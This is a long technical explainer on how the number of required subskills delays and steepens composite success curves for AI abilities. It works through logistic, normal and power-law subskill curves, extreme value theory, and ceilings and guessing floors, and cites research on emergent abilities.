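# How the number of required subskills delays and steepens composite success curves

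## The question and the terms it needs

Many tasks that people give to AI systems have several parts, and failing one part means failing the whole task. For example, a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong. How often a system completes such a task depends on how reliably it handles each part and on how many parts there are.

If a system gets each part of a ten-part task right 80% of the time, and failures on different parts are independent, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8^10 = 0.107). Raising the success rate on each part by 15 percentage points, to 95%, raises the success rate on the whole task by 49 points, to about 60% (0.95^10 = 0.599).

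Researchers have used this arithmetic to explain why some abilities of AI systems seem to appear late and suddenly as the systems grow. In this explanation, requiring more parts delays success on the whole task and makes its rise steeper. The delay is hard to avoid, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. The steepening is less certain, because it depends on how each part improves and on what the graph's horizontal axis measures.

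### Terms

A *subskill* is one thing a system must get right to succeed at a task, such as a digit, a step in a proof, or the colour of an object in a generated picture. A *composite task* succeeds only if all k of its subskills succeed. In the example above, k is 10.

The *product model* is the assumption that composite success equals the product of the subskill success probabilities, p1 × p2 × … × pk, or p^k when all k probabilities are equal. In general, composite success equals the chance that the first subskill succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. The product model replaces these conditional chances with unconditional ones. Without that replacement, ten subskills at 80% each could give any composite success rate from 0% (if every attempt includes at least one failure) to 80% (if all ten fail on the same attempts).

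Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explicitly assume that every step in a chain has the same independent chance of success and that the system never repairs an error. When they tested language models on a long running sum, accuracy per step fell as the models' earlier mistakes accumulated in the preceding text. Composite success can fall much further below what these assumptions predict. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), pairs of skills that succeeded 88% to 100% of the time over two separate calls to a model succeeded only about 1% to 8% of the time when one call had to do both.

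*Log-compute* is the logarithm of the computation used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. In base ten, 10^22 FLOP is 22 and 10^23 FLOP is 23, so each increase of 1 means ten times as much compute. A *success curve* plots the probability of success against log-compute. A common first guess for a subskill is the S-shaped *logistic curve*, 1/(1+e^(-x)), where x is log-compute minus its value at the curve's midpoint, divided by the curve's scale. The table gives four measurements of such a curve, first in units of the scale and then for an invented subskill that reaches 50% at 10^23 FLOP and has a scale of half an order of magnitude.

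| Term | Meaning | Logistic curve | Invented subskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | log-compute at 10% success | x = -2.20 | 21.9 (8 × 10^21 FLOP) |
| Midpoint | log-compute at 50% success | x = 0 | 23 (10^23 FLOP) |
| Transition width | distance from 10% to 90% success | 4.39 units | 2.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 160 |
| Maximum slope | largest gain in success per unit of log-compute | 0.25 per unit | 50 percentage points per order of magnitude |

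A smaller width means a steeper curve. Width and maximum slope usually agree on which of two curves is steeper, but a curve with a steep middle and a long tail can be steep by maximum slope and shallow by width. Anyone who calls a curve "sharp" should therefore say which measure they used.

### The coin argument

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, made the case for steepening in 2023 in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He begins with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short stretch. The change looks sudden only because the jump is measured as pass or fail. Barak argues that not all sudden abilities are artefacts of this kind.

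His reason is that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require success at several things at once. A single error can throw a long chain of reasoning completely off track. He illustrates the effect with k coins that must all land heads. With one coin, moving from 10% to 90% success requires raising the chance of heads by 80 percentage points. With ten coins, it requires raising each coin's chance of heads by only about 20 points, from 79% to 99%.

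Barak also argues that nobody may know how a hard task breaks down into simpler ones until somebody has solved it. A developer could then forecast a model's average error precisely and still be unable to say which new tasks the model will solve. This holds whether or not the composite curve is steep, because the developer cannot predict the delay without knowing k.

### Where the idea came from

Barak joined an argument that had begun a year earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above it. They also noted that a task with a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers, which would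 set a minimum model size, and that a test that scores only the final answer can hide steady progress on the earlier steps.

The coin argument grew out of this second suggestion. Wei and colleagues called the suggestion "at best an incomplete explanation", because sudden rises also appeared on many classification tasks, and because it did not explain why the intermediate steps themselves rose above chance. They wanted an experiment that would build a synthetic task out of sub-tasks, then track how each sub-task improves with scale and when the combination starts to work.

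Their list of cases does contain a pattern that looks like the delay. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and four- to five-digit numbers at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 13 times as much. But these were the two largest models in the family, with none between them, so the factor of 13 is the spacing of the models and only loosely bounds the delay. "Emergence" here also means something close to onset. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the smaller model scored 8% on three-digit addition and the larger 80%, which puts the midpoint somewhere between their two compute levels.

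BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests for language models, was the other early source. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) credit the 2022 BIG-bench paper and the paper by Wei and colleagues with the hypothesis that multi-step reasoning produces emergent abilities. The BIG-bench researchers also created a score for sudden improvement, called "breakthroughness". According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench researchers saw the sudden improvements disappear under measures that allow partial credit.

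Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the formula in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They assumed that a model's average error on each token (a word or fragment of a word) falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then the single-token probability raised to the power L. This requires the tokens to be independent, which they noted is not strictly true, but they found that the formula matched GPT-3's arithmetic fairly well qualitatively. They concluded that the sudden improvement comes from the researcher's choice of score. Barak credits them with the observation about many events at once but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because a user who needs the whole answer has no use for partial credit.

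Andrew Ng uses the same arithmetic to explain why he expects people to see dangerous abilities coming. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he imagines a "combination lock" of ten independent digits. The chance of getting all ten right seems to jump, but the number of correct digits rises gradually and visibly. Seeing that rise requires somebody to know what the digits are and count them, which nobody does for Barak's tasks of unknown composition.

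*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from scoring to learning. The researchers trained an image generator on simple pictures of large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for a small blue triangle, a combination absent from training. The model began to succeed abruptly, around the fortieth pass through the data, when it finally learned to change the colour. The researchers likened composition to a logical AND and proposed that it partly explains why large networks improve so unevenly with size and compute. They scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, one each for shape, colour and size, so the experiment shows how a product behaves during training but doesn't test whether the subskills really multiply.

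*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) expresses the delay as an increase in scale. If a model performs reasonably well on single skills, scaling it up tenfold should bring similar performance on pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase should bring it on groups of four. This predicts when the ability arrives but not how steeply performance rises.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) later tested Wei and colleagues' suggestion on questions with known intermediate steps, with mixed results. A linear regression on the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last one, which in one set of questions was a simple division. The paper attributes this failure to errors accumulating across the steps. That may be right, but accumulating errors should also make the regression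 less accurate at the later intermediate steps, and it predicted those well.

### The horizontal axis

Barak plotted his coin curves against the chance that a single coin lands heads, and then against the logarithm of that chance. The claim about AI progress is instead about curves plotted against log-compute, and changing the axis can reverse the answer.

Okawa and colleagues support their hypothesis with a toy model in which each of n abilities has a fixed chance p of being learned at each time step and is never forgotten. The model therefore has all n abilities after t steps with probability (1-(1-p)^t)^n. They describe the learning curve as much sharper for larger n. If p is small and time is measured in multiples of the average wait for one ability, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.20 units for one ability and 2.98 for ten, so the curve becomes flatter. On a logarithmic time axis, the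 climb becomes shorter, because the task requiring ten abilities reaches 10% so late that another 2.98 units less than triple the elapsed time.

The next table compares this with the coins. It adds one axis that Barak did not plot, the logarithm of the loss. The loss is -ln p, the usual measure of a language model's error on a single prediction.

| Horizontal axis | Width, k = 1 | Width, k = 10 | Composite curve |
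|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: chance of heads, p | 0.80 | 0.20 | steeper |
| Coins: ln p | 2.20 | 0.22 | steeper, by exactly k |
| Coins: logarithm of the loss | 3.08 | 3.08 | later, no steeper |
| Learning: time | 2.20 | 2.98 | flatter |
| Learning: logarithm of time | 3.08 | 1.06 | steeper |

The third row matters most for AI. Ten coins multiply the loss by ten, which on a logarithmic axis shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. Researchers often find that loss falls as a power of model size or compute. Where that holds for the subskill, with the loss heading to zero, plotting against log-compute only reverses and rescales the log-loss axis, so more subskills delay success without steepening the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues used this kind of power law for illustration, so in their formula accuracy rises later for long answers than for short ones, but no faster on a logarithmic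 axis.

Hu and colleagues proved a more general version for steps that improve at different rates. If every step follows such a law, the product either follows it too or improves more slowly. They took this as evidence that multi-step reasoning did not cause the accelerating improvement they had measured on some tasks.

If the subskill follows a logistic curve instead, the composite curve does become steeper than the subskill's own. Raising the subskill from 80% to 95% takes 1.56 units of x, or a sixfold increase in compute for the invented subskill in the first table, and this raises success on the ten-part task from 11% to 60%. The coin example can't show which of the two cases applies, because it doesn't relate success to compute.

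### From an analogy to a prediction

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, asks that a toy model of emergence yield thresholds and transition widths that one can calculate, and that it "predict a curve, not merely offer an analogy". To get from the coins to a curve, a forecaster has to:

1. Choose a success curve for the subskills against log-compute, and say what evidence supports its shape.
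2. Multiply k equal copies of it, and read off the onset, midpoint, width and maximum slope of the result.
3. Allow for unequal subskills, since one that arrives much later than the rest can set the timing almost alone.
4. Count k by a rule fixed before looking at the composite curve. A four-digit sum has a different k in digits than in operations.
5. Test the product on systems whose subskills and composite success are both measurable.
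6. Compare the predicted curve with measured ones, across families of models and across tasks of different length.
7. Only then infer anything from steepness. A steep measured curve may come from many subskills, or from a single subskill that is steep already.

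## How far k equal subskills delay and steepen the curve

Suppose a task needs k subskills that succeed or fail independently, and each one's probability of success follows the same logistic curve, F = 1/(1+e^(-x)). The task then succeeds with probability P = F^k.

A task with k equal subskills reaches success rate P when each subskill reaches F = P^(1/k). Inverting the logistic formula gives the log-compute at which a subskill reaches that rate, x = ln(F/(1-F)). For example, a ten-part task reaches 50% when each subskill reaches 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which happens at x = ln(0.933/0.067) = 2.63.

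The table gives the results in units of the subskill's scale, measured from the subskill's midpoint. The last row gives the values that the others approach as k grows.

| k | Onset (10%) | Midpoint (50%) | 90% success | Transition width | Maximum slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.250 |
| 2 | -0.77 | 0.88 | 2.92 | 3.69 | 0.296 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.91 | 3.85 | 3.31 | 0.335 |
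| 10 | 1.35 | 2.63 | 4.55 | 3.20 | 0.350 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 4.97 | 6.86 | 3.10 | 0.366 |
| very large | ln k - 0.83 | ln k + 0.37 | ln k + 2.25 | 3.08 | 0.368 |

The delay keeps growing as k increases. Going from 10 subskills to 100 moves the midpoint by 2.33 units, and each further tenfold increase moves it by about ln 10 = 2.30. The steepening, however, is nearly complete by k = 10. Adding a second subskill produces more than half of the maximum possible narrowing. The first nine extra subskills reduce the width by 1.20 units in total, the next ninety reduce it by 0.10, and any beyond that could reduce it by at most another 0.01.

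Statisticians call F^k a generalized logistic distribution. *Generalized Logistic Distribution*, a documentation page for the Python library SciPy, gives the same inversion in the form -log(q^(-1/c)-1), where q is P and c is k, so a few lines of code can reproduce the table. The page for version 1.5.4 restricts x to positive values, which must be a mistake, because at c = 1 half of the rise happens below x = 0. The formula also works for non-integer values of k.

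### What happens to the coin argument

Barak observed on the blog Windows on Theory that the chance of k coins all landing heads "sharply increases" as each coin's chance of heads rises. With ten coins, raising the chance of all heads from 10% to 90% takes a gain of only about 20 percentage points per coin, compared with 80 for a single coin.

Those 20 points equal a quarter of a subskill's gain from 10% to 90%, but they take 3.20 units of log-compute, 73% of the 4.39 units needed for that whole gain. They take this much because a logistic curve climbs slowly near the top. Most of the advantage in the coin picture therefore disappears once the horizontal axis is log-compute.

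The product model explains the long flat stretch near zero on graphs of emergent abilities better than the sharp rise that follows. When each of ten subskills succeeds 63% of the time, the whole task still succeeds only 1% of the time. Anyone who measures only the whole task misses the period when the subskills improve fastest, so the later rise looks more sudden than it is.

### The limit on the maximum slope

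The slope of a logistic curve at any point is F(1-F). Only logistic curves have this property, as *The zeta(2) limit in the random assignment problem* notes. The slope of the composite curve follows from the chain rule:

dP/dx = kF^(k-1) × F(1-F) = kF^k(1-F)

This expression is largest where its derivative with respect to F, kF^(k-1) × (k-(k+1)F), equals zero, which happens at F = k/(k+1). Putting that value back in gives the maximum slope:

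(k/(k+1))^(k+1)

For one subskill this is (1/2)^2 = 1/4. With m = k+1, its logarithm for any k is m × ln(1-1/m) = -1 - 1/(2m) - 1/(3m^2) - … Every term after the -1 shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the maximum slope rises steadily towards e^(-1) = 0.368 and never reaches it. No number of equal logistic subskills can therefore make the curve more than 47% steeper than the curve for one subskill. The invented subskill in the earlier table gains at most 50 percentage points per order of magnitude of compute, so a task built from any number of such subskills gains at most 74.

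At F = k/(k+1), the odds of success on each subskill, F/(1-F), equal k, so requiring k subskills delays the steepest point of the composite curve to exactly x = ln k.

### The same result in orders of magnitude

If a subskill goes from 10% to 90% success as compute rises a hundredfold, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, its 4.39 units of x cover two orders of magnitude, so one unit is 0.455 orders, or a factor of 2.85. Requiring ten such subskills moves the onset from x = -2.20 to x = 1.35. This shift of 3.55 units is 1.61 orders of magnitude, or 41 times as much compute. The other entries convert to compute in the same way.

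| | 10% success | 50% success | 90% success | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subskill | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 | 10^24 | 2.0 |
| Ten subskills | 4.1 × 10^23 (41 times later) | 1.6 × 10^24 (16 times) | 1.2 × 10^25 (12 times) | 1.45 |
| A hundred subskills | 5.1 × 10^24 (510 times) | 1.8 × 10^25 (180 times) | 1.3 × 10^26 (130 times) | 1.41 |

The curve steepens because its onset is delayed more than its 90% point. With ten subskills, reaching the onset takes 41 times as much compute and reaching the 90% point takes 12 times as much, so the climb between them takes a 28-fold increase in compute instead of a hundredfold one. A developer would notice that change, but the delay is the larger effect.

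The table measures delay in units of the subskill's scale, so the delay in compute depends heavily on how gradual the subskill curve is. If a subskill needs a tenfold rise in compute to go from 10% to 90%, ten of them together reach 50% at about 4 times the compute that one needs. If it needs a ten-thousandfold rise, they reach 50% at about 250 times the compute. The proportional narrowing is 27% in every case. A wrong subskill scale therefore distorts a predicted composite curve more than a small error in k does.

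The results above assume a logarithmic compute axis. On a linear axis, the composite curve rises more gradually than the curve for a single subskill. One subskill climbs from 10% to 90% over an extra 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, while the ten-part task needs an extra 1.1 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. The ten-part task's climb would therefore be more expensive for a developer who pays for compute by the FLOP.

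The relationship between k and the delay also gives the number of subskills a system can combine. Once the subskills are reliable, a system can succeed at about 0.69 × e^x of them together half the time. In this example, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies that number by about nine.

### Why the delay continues and the steepening stops

We can explain the difference by replacing the single fixed hurdle that Barak's athlete had to clear with k hurdles of random height, one for each subskill. Here x is how high the athlete can jump, and F(x) is the chance that a hurdle is no higher than x. Clearing all k hurdles means clearing the highest one, so the composite success curve is the distribution of the highest of k random thresholds. The average of this highest threshold measures the delay, and its spread measures how gradual the curve is.

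*On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges* (Papadatos, 2016) gives the average for logistic thresholds as the harmonic number H(k-1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k-1). This grows without limit, roughly as ln k + 0.58.

Hu and Lin (2018) show in *Characterizations of the Logistic and Related Distributions* that subtracting an independent, exponentially distributed random amount with mean 1/(k-1) from the highest of k logistic thresholds gives exactly the distribution of the highest of k-1 thresholds. This amount has variance 1/(k-1)^2, and the variances of independent amounts add. The k-th subskill therefore raises the average of the highest threshold by 1/(k-1) and lowers its variance by 1/(k-1)^2.

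The second subskill therefore raises the average by 1 and lowers the variance by 1, while the eleventh raises the average by 0.1 and lowers the variance by only 0.01. The total increase in the average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, but the total reduction in variance, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. A single logistic threshold has variance π²/3, or about 3.29, so adding subskills can remove at most half of it. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by 29%, close to the 30% limit on how much the transition width can narrow.

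The hurdles also explain the logarithm. A new hurdle matters only if it is higher than all the earlier ones, and the k-th hurdle has a 1 in k chance of that. When it is higher, it exceeds the previous record by about one unit on average, however high that record is, because the upper tail of a logistic distribution falls by the same factor with each unit. The k-th hurdle therefore raises the expected height of the highest hurdle by about 1/k, and these increases add up to roughly ln k.

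The toy learning model of Okawa and colleagues behaves in a related way, although its horizontal axis is training time. They found that the time at which a system has acquired n abilities with a chosen probability grows logarithmically with n. Their thresholds are waiting times, which follow an almost exactly exponential distribution when the chance of learning at each step is small. *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) shows that the highest of N exponential thresholds with mean 1 has a mean equal to the harmonic number H(N) and a variance that levels off at π²/6. The final shape is the same in both models, but a single exponential threshold has variance 1, so here the spread grows towards the limit that the logistic case approaches from above. This is why the learning curve became flatter on a linear time axis.

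### A quick start and a slow finish

Adding subskills steepens the lower half of the curve more than the upper half. With one subskill, the logistic curve takes 2.20 units to rise from 10% to 50% success and another 2.20 to rise from 50% to 90%. With ten subskills, these distances fall to 1.28 and 1.91 units. As the number of subskills grows without limit, the reductions approach 45% and 14%. The steepest point also moves down, from 50% success with one subskill to 39% with ten, and approaches 37% (1/e) as more are added.

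Adding subskills steepens the bottom of the curve much more than the top. Going from 1% to 10% success takes 2.40 units with one subskill and 0.81 with ten. Going from 90% to 99% starts later with ten subskills but takes almost as long, 2.35 units compared with 2.40 for one. Near the top, the failure rate of the whole task is roughly k times that of one subskill, so both fall by about the same factor per unit.

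This can mislead a forecaster who has watched a ten-part task climb from 10% to 50% and assumes the second half of the curve will mirror the first. Where a symmetric curve would reach 90%, the task succeeds 82% of the time. With the hundredfold subskill above, reaching 90% takes nearly twice as much compute as the symmetric forecast predicts.

### Slope at very low success rates

Percentage points hide what happens near zero. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is invisible on an ordinary graph, yet it multiplies success by ten. The log-log slope measures this proportional growth. To get it for the composite curve, divide the ordinary slope kF^k(1-F) by P = F^k, which leaves k(1-F), or in terms of the composite success rate:

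log-log slope = k(1-P^(1/k))

This is the slope per unit of x. Dividing it by the subskill's scale in natural-log units of compute gives the slope per proportional gain in compute. For the hundredfold subskill that scale is 1.05, so the two slopes are almost equal.

When success is extremely rare, P^(1/k) is close to zero and the log-log slope is close to k. If each of ten subskills then improves by 1%, their product improves by about 10%. But with ten subskills, the slope reaches 9 only when each subskill succeeds 10% of the time, which means the whole task succeeds once in ten billion attempts.

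At any success rate P that people can measure, the log-log slope is at most -ln P, regardless of k. This follows from the inequality 1-u ≤ -ln u, which holds for any u between 0 and 1, by setting u = P^(1/k) and multiplying both sides by k. At 1% success, the slope is therefore at most 4.6.

| k | Slope at 10% success | Slope at 1% | Slope at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
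| 5 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 3.69 | 6.84 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 4.50 | 10.87 |
| Ceiling | 2.30 | 4.61 | 11.51 |

Suppose a developer doubles the compute of a system that succeeds at a task 1% of the time. Success rises to 1.9% if the task requires one hundredfold subskill, to about 7% if it requires ten, and to only about 9% if it requires a million. One subskill is easy to tell from ten at this level, but the small difference between ten and a million limits what anyone can infer about k from such a slope.

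The values in the last column can be measured on some tasks. Hu and colleagues devised PassUntil, a method in which a language model keeps answering a question until one or two answers pass, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. This let them detect success rates of about one in 100,000 in small models that score zero on a conventional test. At that success rate, the slopes for 5, 10 and 100 subskills differ enough to tell apart.

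### The log-minus-log plot

So far every result except the product itself has depended on the logistic curve. One way of drawing success curves makes the effect of k the same for every subskill shape. Instead of P, plot ln(-ln P) against log-compute. The quantity -ln P is zero for perfect success and grows as success becomes rarer, and the second logarithm spreads out both ends of the scale. High points on the plot mean low success:

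| Success | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, ln(-ln P) | 1.53 | 0.83 | -0.37 | -2.25 | -4.60 |

The proof that k only shifts this curve takes one line. If P = F^k, then -ln P = k × (-ln F), and taking logarithms gives:

ln(-ln P) = ln k + ln(-ln F)

This argument doesn't use the formula for F, so requiring k equal and independent subskills raises the whole plot by ln k for any subskill curve. Ten subskills raise it by 2.30, and at every level of compute a ten-part task lies 0.69 above a five-part task made of the same subskills.

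The horizontal delay depends on how steeply the subskill's curve falls. To regain the success rate it had before the lift, a system needs enough extra compute for the curve to drop by ln k. Where the curve drops by 1 per unit of x, the delay is ln k units, and where it drops more slowly, the delay is longer.

The plot also shows why the steepening is limited. The curve for a logistic subskill starts almost flat and bends downwards. It drops by 0.39 per unit of x at 10% success, by 0.72 at 50% and by 0.95 at 90%, and the rate approaches 1 as x increases. With one subskill, success rises from 10% to 90% across the bend, where the average rate is 0.70. With ten, the same rise happens further right, where each subskill is between 79% and 99% reliable and the average rate is 0.96. The vertical distance is 3.08 in both cases, and dividing it by the average rate gives a width of 4.39 for one subskill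 and 3.20 for ten. Since the rate cannot exceed 1, the width cannot fall below 3.08 for any number of subskills.

The plot has two practical weaknesses. First, it works only on tests where guessing scores zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, so a model with no skill appears at a height of 0.33, as though it had made real progress. Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks without this problem. Second, the shift by ln k holds for a single task, or for tasks that share the same k and F, but not for the average over a mixed test. When Hu and colleagues fitted a straight line on this plot to average scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 6.55% success for their largest model, which scored 5.99%. When they fitted each problem separately, using the model's loss to help with the hardest ones, they predicted 5.987%.

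They also used the plot, with the logarithm of model size on the horizontal axis, to classify how abilities grow. They treat a straight line as the normal case and call a downward bend, where the curve drops faster as models grow, "accelerated emergence". They found it on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples. Changing the number of equal subskills only shifts the curve vertically, so it cannot cause such a bend, whereas a logistic subskill bends this way even when k is 1. A subskill whose loss falls to zero as a power of compute is a straight line on this plot, so adding more such subskills brings no steepening. If a subskill's curve kept bending downwards with no limit on its rate, the steepening would continue.

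## Choosing the shape of the subskill curve

How much the number of required subskills, k, steepens a composite curve depends on how each subskill approaches 100% success. A ten-part task rises from 10% to 90% success as each part rises from 79% to 99%. A hundred-part task makes the same rise as each part goes from 97.7% to 99.9%. The lower part of the subskill curve doesn't affect either rise, so two subskill curves that look alike up to 90% can give very different predictions.

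The four shapes below show how large the difference is. Each describes a subskill that succeeds 10% of the time at 10^22 FLOP and 90% of the time at 10^24 FLOP, like the hundredfold subskill in the previous section.

### Four shapes

On the logistic curve, F = 1/(1+e^(-x)), the failure rate near the top falls as a power of compute. In this example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts failures about ninefold, from 10% at 10^24 FLOP to 1.2% at 10^25 and 0.14% at 10^26. As the previous section showed, the composite curve is nearly as steep as it will get with ten subskills, and its width never falls below 70% of its original value.

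The normal curve, F = Φ(z), also called the probit curve, gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below z, where z is log-compute measured from the midpoint in standard deviations. Between 10% and 90% it stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve, but above 90% its failure rate falls much faster, to 0.5% at 10^25 FLOP and 0.006% at 10^26. The composite curve therefore keeps steepening as subskills are added, though slowly. Its width falls to 58% of its original value with ten subskills, 42% with a hundred and about 24% with a million.

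The power-law-error curve, F = exp(-c C^(-a)), is the shape that follows when the negative log of success falls as a power of compute C. Raising it to the power k gives:

F^k = exp(-kc C^(-a)) = exp(-c (C/k^(1/a))^(-a))

The middle expression is the original formula with c replaced by kc. The last is the original curve evaluated at C/k^(1/a), so the composite task at compute C succeeds exactly as often as one subskill does with k^(1/a) times less compute. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve moves right by (ln k)/a without changing shape, so its width and maximum slope stay the same. Hu and colleagues used the same step when they added up a separate c for every token in an answer. In the hundredfold example, a is 0.67, and the failure rate falls to 2.2% at 10^25 FLOP and 0.5% at 10^26.

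The fourth shape describes a subskill whose failure rate falls only as a power of log-compute. One such curve is F = exp(-(s/x)^b), where x is the number of orders of magnitude of compute above some starting point. Requiring k subskills raises F to the power k, which multiplies s by k^(1/b) and so stretches the curve away from the starting point instead of shifting it. With b = 2, ten subskills make the transition 3.2 times as wide and a hundred make it 10 times as wide. A starting point of 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP and s = 0.826 reproduce the subskill in the example. Its failure rate is still 5.3% at 10^25 FLOP and 3.2% at 10^26.

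The table shows how wide the composite curve is compared with the curve for one subskill, and how much more compute the composite task needs to reach 50%.

| Subskill curve | Width, k = 10 | Width, k = 100 | Delay at 50%, k = 10 | Delay at 50%, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58% | 42% | 15 times | 83 times |
| Logistic | 73% | 70% | 16 times | 180 times |
| Power-law-error | 100% | 100% | 31 times | 970 times |
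| Power of log-compute, b = 2 | 316% | 1,000% | 140 times | 850 million times |

Requiring more subskills delays success on the composite task under all four subskill curve shapes, but it steepens the composite curve under only two of them. Delay and steepening also trade off. When a subskill improves slowly near the top, composite success comes later and rises more gradually.

The pattern follows from how fast a subskill's curve drops on the log-minus-log plot. A faster drop makes the composite's climb from 10% to 90% success narrower, and adding subskills moves that climb to the right. As it moves, the rate of the drop settles at a fixed value for a logistic subskill and keeps growing for a normal one. The rate is constant for a power-law-error curve, and it shrinks when failures fall as a power of log-compute.

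### The extreme value theorem

In the hurdle picture, the composite curve is the distribution of the highest of k random thresholds. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, proved between the 1920s and the 1940s, applies when this distribution can be shifted and rescaled so that its shape converges as k grows. The limiting shape then belongs to one of only three families, whatever distribution the thresholds came from.

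The power-law-error curve, plotted against log compute, is a Gumbel curve, exp(-e^(-x)). It keeps its shape as k grows because it already has the limiting shape that composites of logistic or normal subskills approach.

The Fréchet family is the limit when very high thresholds are fairly common. This is the case for a subskill whose failure rate falls as a power of log-compute, and its composite curves widen without bound as more subskills are required.

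The reversed Weibull family is the limit when thresholds have a maximum, so that a subskill becomes flawless at a finite point. Barak's coins are an example, because the chance of heads cannot exceed 100%. On that axis, the width of the composite curve falls to 0.20 with ten coins and 0.02 with a hundred. The curve steepens in proportion to the number of coins because the axis has an upper limit. Log-compute has no upper limit, so a subskill would behave this way only if its failure rate reached exactly zero, perhaps because the system started passing its arithmetic to a calculator.

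The theorem determines the final shape but not the width. Logistic and normal subskills both lead to the Gumbel shape, but as more subskills are required, the width levels off for logistic subskills and keeps shrinking for normal ones. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shape settles, and the shape won't settle if a subskill's success rate plateaus below 100%.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose a subskill levels off at a ceiling u, so that its success rate is u × G, where G rises from 0 to 1. A task that needs k such subskills succeeds with probability u^k × G^k, so its ceiling is u^k. If each subskill levels off at 98%, a 20-subskill task can never succeed more than 0.98^20 = 67% of the time. Because it never reaches 90%, it has no transition width as defined here. The ceiling also lengthens the delay by making the task need 2.5 times as much compute to reach 50%, if the subskills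 are hundredfold logistic.

Small differences in the subskill ceiling have large effects on composite success. Raising the ceiling from 98% to 99% lifts the limit on the 20-subskill task from 67% to 82%, and raising it to 99.5% lifts the limit to 90%. The cause of the ceiling matters just as much. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a subskill test, a flawless system scores 98%, and raising that score to the 20th power underestimates its success on the composite task. Somebody has to read the failed questions to distinguish answer-key errors from real failures.

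Fitting a ceiling to scores works only when some scores come close to it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted power-law-error curves to twelve benchmarks, using language models they trained at Apple. When they added a ceiling to the formula, seven benchmarks kept a ceiling of 100%. Three others got ceilings between 90% and 95%. On two of these, the average error in forecasts for larger models fell, from 3.0 percentage points to 0.8 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and from 1.5 to 0.2 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On the remaining two, the fitted ceilings were 78% and 51%, which the researchers considered unlikely to be correct because every score used in the fit was far from perfect.

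Guessing keeps the subskill curve above zero even when a system has no skill. If such a system gets a yes/no subskill right half the time, the success rate on that subskill is 1/2 + G/2. With ten such subskills, guessing alone completes the whole task only 0.1% of the time, but it still matters at higher skill levels because it halves the failures on each subskill. Ten yes/no subskills therefore behave roughly like five that can't be guessed. With a logistic G, the ten yes/no subskills reach 50% success on the whole task at x = 1.87, compared with 1.91 for five unguessable subskills and 2.63 for ten.

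A floor on the whole task works differently. If the task ends in a choice between four options, a system that can't work out the answer still gets it right a quarter of the time by guessing. Success is then 25% plus 75% of F^k, and the floor stays at 25% for any k. The usual correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by one minus the guessing rate. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the guessing rate for some tests by averaging the scores of ten very small models. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, they got 29% instead of the expected 25%. Correcting with 25% would have made an unskilled model appear to have made some progress.

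### What researchers have fitted

Several studies have fit sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, to benchmark scores. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow smooth sigmoids that are predictable from small models. The horizontal axis of these curves measures general capability, which model families gain from compute at different rates. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, list David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) among the studies that found sigmoids relating training scale to accuracy.

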